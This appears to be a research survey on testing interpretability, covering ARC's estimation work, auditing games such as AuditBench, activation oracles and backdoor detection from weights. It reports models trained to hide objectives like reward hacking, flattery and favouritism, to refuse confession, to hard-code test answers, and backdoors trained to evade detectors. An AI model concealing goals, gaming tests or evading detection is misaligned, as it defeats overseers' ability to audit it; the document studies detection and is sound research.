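ARC now mostly tests whether an estimate based on a network's structure is as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation, which is an easier test than full understanding. This measures an explanation by the number of queries it saves. For the network with 10 parameters, a few operations gave its accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000, while random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to do the same.

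ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, that makes this possible. An explanation could pass a simple version of the test just by containing the answer, so ARC requires it to help with questions drawn at random from a large set and judges the estimates only by their average error. Each estimate must also follow from the network's structure. A procedure that tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 each time may count those 100 results, but it may not assume that other inputs give the same output.

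When a network has useful structure, knowing that structure can greatly reduce the number of inputs needed to estimate how often it fails. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find the failure. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability from about a million inputs and multiply the results. But if the conditions were not independent, the estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

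*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports ARC's first published success with networks of several layers. The networks have random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method passes a summary of the activations, including their averages, variances and relationships with each other, from layer to layer. Suppose a unit multiplies two independent, normally distributed inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results and replaces negative sums with zero. If the inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 5, and the unit's average activation can be calculated without queries as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

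ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the full method is significantly more accurate than sampling for wide networks. The theorem concerns the average over random weights as the width increases, so it gives no guarantee for a particular network. According to the paper, the method can't yet handle trained networks and must do so to be of practical use. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest ARC has since set up for better estimates, again for networks with random weights.

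### At the size of a language model

Language models are easy to query, but the answer to one query doesn't limit the answers to similar queries, as it would under the steepness limit L. One token can't be changed into another by small steps, and adding a single "not" can reverse the output. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so testing every replacement for one token in a prompt takes 50,000 queries, and testing every pair of replacements for two tokens takes 2.5 billion. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often an explanation fails, but it can easily miss rare failures.

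The cubic proof would take roughly 10¹⁶ operations if it were scaled to a vocabulary of 50,000 with everything else unchanged. This is feasible, so proof length isn't the main obstacle. But the argument that three different numbers are enough relies on the network having one layer and no neurons outside its attention head. A language model has dozens of layers of attention and of neurons. Each would add errors, and a proof must assume that these combine in the worst way. The proof would also need an exact definition of a good continuation of a text, and none exists.

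The difficulty with surprise accounting is finding the explanation at all. Even the smallest Pythia model has about 160,000 times as many parameters as the network that ARC could not fully explain. Counting bits also requires describing the inputs, which is simple for random numbers but not for human writing. ARC hopes a program will eventually build the explanation while the network trains, but expects that the explanation may be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read.

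## Do investigators with more access explain networks better?

Nobody can yet calculate how much information it takes to understand a language model, but researchers can compare what investigators find with different kinds of access. They do this with auditing games, in which someone trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Black-box access lets them send the model text and read its replies. White-box access also lets them inspect or change its weights and activations.

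These games test whether an investigator can discover something true about a model's behaviour, not whether explanations of its units are correct. An investigator could find the behaviour by luck while relying on a wrongly labelled feature, or miss it despite labelling every feature correctly.

### A game with four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) studied a model they had trained to conceal its objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective, according to a summary in *AuditBench* by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026).

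Four teams are too few to show much. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would be compatible with any chance from about 19 to 99 per cent. Such a result also could not establish that access helps, even if the three successful teams had some access that the fourth lacked. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the team without that access one time in four.

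To separate the value of training data from that of weights and activations, we would need at least four groups of teams: one with neither, one with only the data, one with only the weights and activations, and one with both. A team with both might find a passage in the training data that describes the behaviour, and succeed without learning anything about a unit. We would need about 39 teams per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent. As Sheshadri and colleagues point out, human teams are also hard to find, and they can't play again once they know the answer.

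### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an agent based on a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training. This made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

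The agent could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set-up, or 896 times per set-up.

Three of the black-box tools change the usual form of a chat. In text completion, the model continues raw text. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. The table includes the best three tools and the worst.

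| Tool added to chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three methods, it succeeded 34.5 to 35 per cent of the time, no better than with chat alone. The improvement came from trying many varied prompts, not from a new kind of access.

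The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoder features, two forms of steering, a method that turns a middle layer's activations directly into tokens, and a language model that describes activations. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for models that had learned from documents and by 3.8 for models that had learned from conversations.

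The agent could have ignored the extra information, so the drop must come from how the agent used it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. In another case, the agent failed to use good evidence. The model under investigation cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

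One of the best results for white-box tools came from a model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with autoencoder features and in 14 with the model that describes activations. With each of two black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the tools may work less well on a new model.

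No white-box tool helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. Three of the five tools used activations from 50 general prompts, and if none of those prompts mentioned Anthropic, the behaviour may not have shown up in the activations. User sampling, with the helper's prompts, revealed the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training. It worked because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which the general prompts may have lacked.

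In *AuditBench*, how a model had been trained affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. *AuditBench* used one main base model and a single investigating agent, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence.

A later benchmark, *How to train your model organism* (2026), uses models with planted biases in clinical reasoning. It reports that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that stated their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. A benchmark's results on white-box access may therefore depend on how much its models reveal in their replies.

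### Asking another model about the activations

An investigator who can't interpret activations can ask a model trained to answer questions about them. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model, called the decoder, on another model's activations together with questions and answers about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider range of tasks and tested them in auditing games.

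To question an Activation Oracle, the investigator runs the target model on a text and records some activation vectors. The question to the oracle contains one placeholder token for each vector. After the oracle's second layer, a program changes the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|,

where v is the recorded vector and the bars stand for length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 10), the program adds (0, 5) and gets (3, 9). The target's vector thus contributes its direction but not its length.

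Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples. The training tasks were to answer questions about the target's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. These activations all came from the original model, but the oracle then had to interpret copies that had acquired secrets through further training. An auditor who wanted to repeat this would also need access to the original model.

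In one game, the target gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. In a game with hidden instructions, the oracles scored 59 per cent and the best earlier white-box method scored 52 per cent. The oracles equalled or beat the best black-box method in two of three such games.

A fourth test used the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. The oracle scored about 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice. An older white-box method got the same score, and both scored slightly higher than black-box methods.

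### Do the answers come from the activations?

A decoder may recover a model's input text from its activations and add facts from the decoder's own training, which can be mistaken for information encoded in the model. For example, given activations from a text about the United States, a decoder could recover the words "United States" and add "dollar" itself. In that case, the investigator could have gotten the same answer by asking any language model about the text.

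*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three controls. The simplest gave a language model the original text and the question, but no activations. On six sets of factual questions from earlier work, Llama averaged 0.64 with the text alone, the same as a decoder trained by Pan and colleagues' method. A second model, Ministral, did better with the text alone, averaging 0.68 against the decoder's 0.61.

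In another control, a separate model rebuilt the input text from the activations, and Llama answered from the rebuilt text. Its average over the six sets was again 0.64, which shows that the activations contain enough of the text to explain the decoder's scores. Good scores on these questions are therefore no evidence that the decoder does more than recover the text and answer from it, though the control doesn't show that it works this way.

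In the strongest control, Li and colleagues taught the target, but not the decoder, facts about invented people. The questions to the target contained only a person's name.

| Facts taught to the target | Decoder's accuracy on country of origin |
|---|---|
| Fitted the nationality suggested by the name | 0.72 |
| Shuffled among the people | 0.03 |
| Made-up names and made-up countries | 0.00 |

The decoder also scored zero on the other five made-up attributes, such as favourite food. In the test with shuffled facts, its answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones, even though the target had never learned the unshuffled facts. The decoder was evidently guessing from the names.

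Li and colleagues then reversed the test by teaching the made-up facts to the decoder but not the target. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, since the target's activations couldn't contain the facts. The decoder's accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute.

Activation Oracles did somewhat better on a similar test. In Karvonen and colleagues' own version of the shuffled facts, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent for an untrained decoder to about 14 per cent for their fully trained one. Neither the name nor the oracle's own knowledge could supply the answers, so some of them probably came from the activations, although part of the gain could be better guessing. But the target models got more than 80 per cent right when asked directly, so reading activations is a poor way to get information that a model will give when asked.

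The secret-word game is a better test of their value, because the word appears in neither the prompt nor the target's output, but good results on it may not carry over to other tasks. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the published oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong and confidently invented details when pressed. Many of their apparent successes could have come from reconstructing the nearby text.

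Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to remove this shortcut during training. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked it questions about the second that would be hard to answer from the first part's text alone. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

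They also made one direct comparison with access to the text, on the question of why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with activations from one token and 2.10 with activations from 50. The target model itself scored below 2.10 when it answered from the full text. This is evidence that activations can add something to the text, but it comes from one task, and grading by language models is noisy.

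Some errors come from how the oracle expresses its answer. When asked whether a model was flattering the user, an oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "No". Its relative preference for "Yes" still separated flattery from other cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. Asking the same question several times also helps. In the secret-word game, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, which raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent but left answers for only 19.4 per cent of the questions.

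### Giving a language model the weights

Weights can provide clues about how a network would respond to inputs that nobody has run, so they may help to find backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. WeightLens analyses weights using fixed rules, but two recent studies gave weights to a language model.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to read transformers with about 2,000 weights. A small learned layer turns each row of a weight matrix into a vector, tagged by source matrix, that the Qwen model can process like a token.

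They first had the Qwen model simulate part of a transformer in one step. Its accuracy stopped at 45 per cent, the same as predicting from that part's inputs while ignoring its weights. When they gave it one matrix multiplication at a time and used ordinary code for the other operations, accuracy reached 99 per cent on new transformers. The Qwen model had learned to multiply by the weights but could not combine the steps itself.

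They trained another version to detect backdoors by answering 17 questions about weights, such as whether one pathway was unusually strong. The transformers used for training had harmless peculiarities but no backdoors. The next table gives AUROC on new transformers, half of which had a backdoor. The detector in the middle column is a formula for finding strong pathways through the attention layer.

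| Type of backdoor | Formula | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| The same, trained to look normal to detectors | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Trigger in the first position, only weakly trained | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The formula works well on the backdoors that suit it but is nearly useless on the last two types, while the oracle does moderately well on all four. The paper's main comparison is less clear. For first-position triggers, it lists 0.93 for the oracle and 0.752 for the best formula, but the table lists 0.927 for the formula on the same type of trigger.

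Even with an AUROC of 0.93, most of the networks the oracle flags would be clean if backdoors were rare. At the setting Kabra and colleagues describe, it catches 94 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 5 per cent of the flagged networks would have one. The oracle also doesn't identify the trigger, so correctly flagging a network reveals little about what any of its units do.

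The published baselines also read only the weights, so the study can't show whether weights are more useful than queries. Someone who could run the network could test for triggers in the first position by trying each of the 1,000 tokens there with ten different endings, which takes only 10,000 runs of a tiny network. A token that always produced the same class would be easy to notice.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, the weights of image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 weights per classifier. Claude had no special training for the task, no tools and no way to run the classifiers. Ahmed wanted to check a report by Takehi and colleagues that another model, GPT-6 Astra, could tell which game a small network played from the network's weights. The prompt in that test labelled the inputs,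 for example as obstacles or rewards, which gave the weights some meaning from the start.

Claude was good at arithmetic on individual layers. For example, the classifiers store running variances that start at 1 and keep 90 per cent of their old value at each training step. Claude saw values near 0.9³ = 0.729 in one network and correctly inferred that its training had stopped after about three steps.

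Claude was much worse at working out what the outputs meant. It recognised classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with about 90 per cent confidence. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one of them, which changed nothing else. Claude still found that four outputs formed a group, but didn't realise these were now the vehicles. It named them by their positions in the standard list, so it called automobiles deer and trucks horses. Its interpretations of class pairs, nine in all, were all wrong.

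When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each layer's arrays, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, but with confidence reduced to 45 per cent. Claude also named CIFAR-10 as the training dataset for all three classifiers that had been trained on pictures of fast food. Like Li and colleagues' decoder, it used prior knowledge in place of missing information.

Claude's explanations of a satellite image classifier show that a description of a unit can be right while a conclusion about the network is wrong. Claude described one unit as responding to dark green and connected it to output 4. The unit did respond to green, most strongly in pictures of trees. Output 4 stood for trees, but Claude called it "frog" because it mistook the network for a classifier of animals. Claude also described another unit as responding to blue, but that unit's activation tended to fall as pictures became bluer.

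Most of these results, including the one with renumbered outputs, come from single runs. Following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader, so the study doesn't show what Claude could do with tools. Running the classifier on a few labelled satellite pictures would have shown at once that "frog" was wrong.

### Which comparisons are missing?

*AuditBench* reports a gain of 16 to 22 percentage points from varied prompts, which need only black-box access. This is the clearest gain from any addition in these studies. White-box tools improved results on some models and worsened them on others. But the comparison wasn't quite even, because a helper model wrote inputs for the best black-box tools, while most of the white-box tools used the same 50 general prompts. Nobody has tested whether activations would be more useful if the helper model chose the inputs for them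 too.

None of the 13 set-ups let the agent search the model's training data, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether the data would have helped more than the weights. The benchmark also lacks the control that Li and colleagues used. Showing that an oracle's success depends on activations would require a set-up that gave the agent a model to answer the same questions from the text of the 50 prompts.

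Researchers who compare levels of access also rarely check whether the explanations of units that investigators rely on are correct. *AuditBench* counts a run as a success if the agent names the hidden behaviour, whether or not the feature labels it used were correct. Researchers could test those labels on new inputs, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL, and then see whether agents with accurate labels find more hidden behaviours than agents with inaccurate ones.
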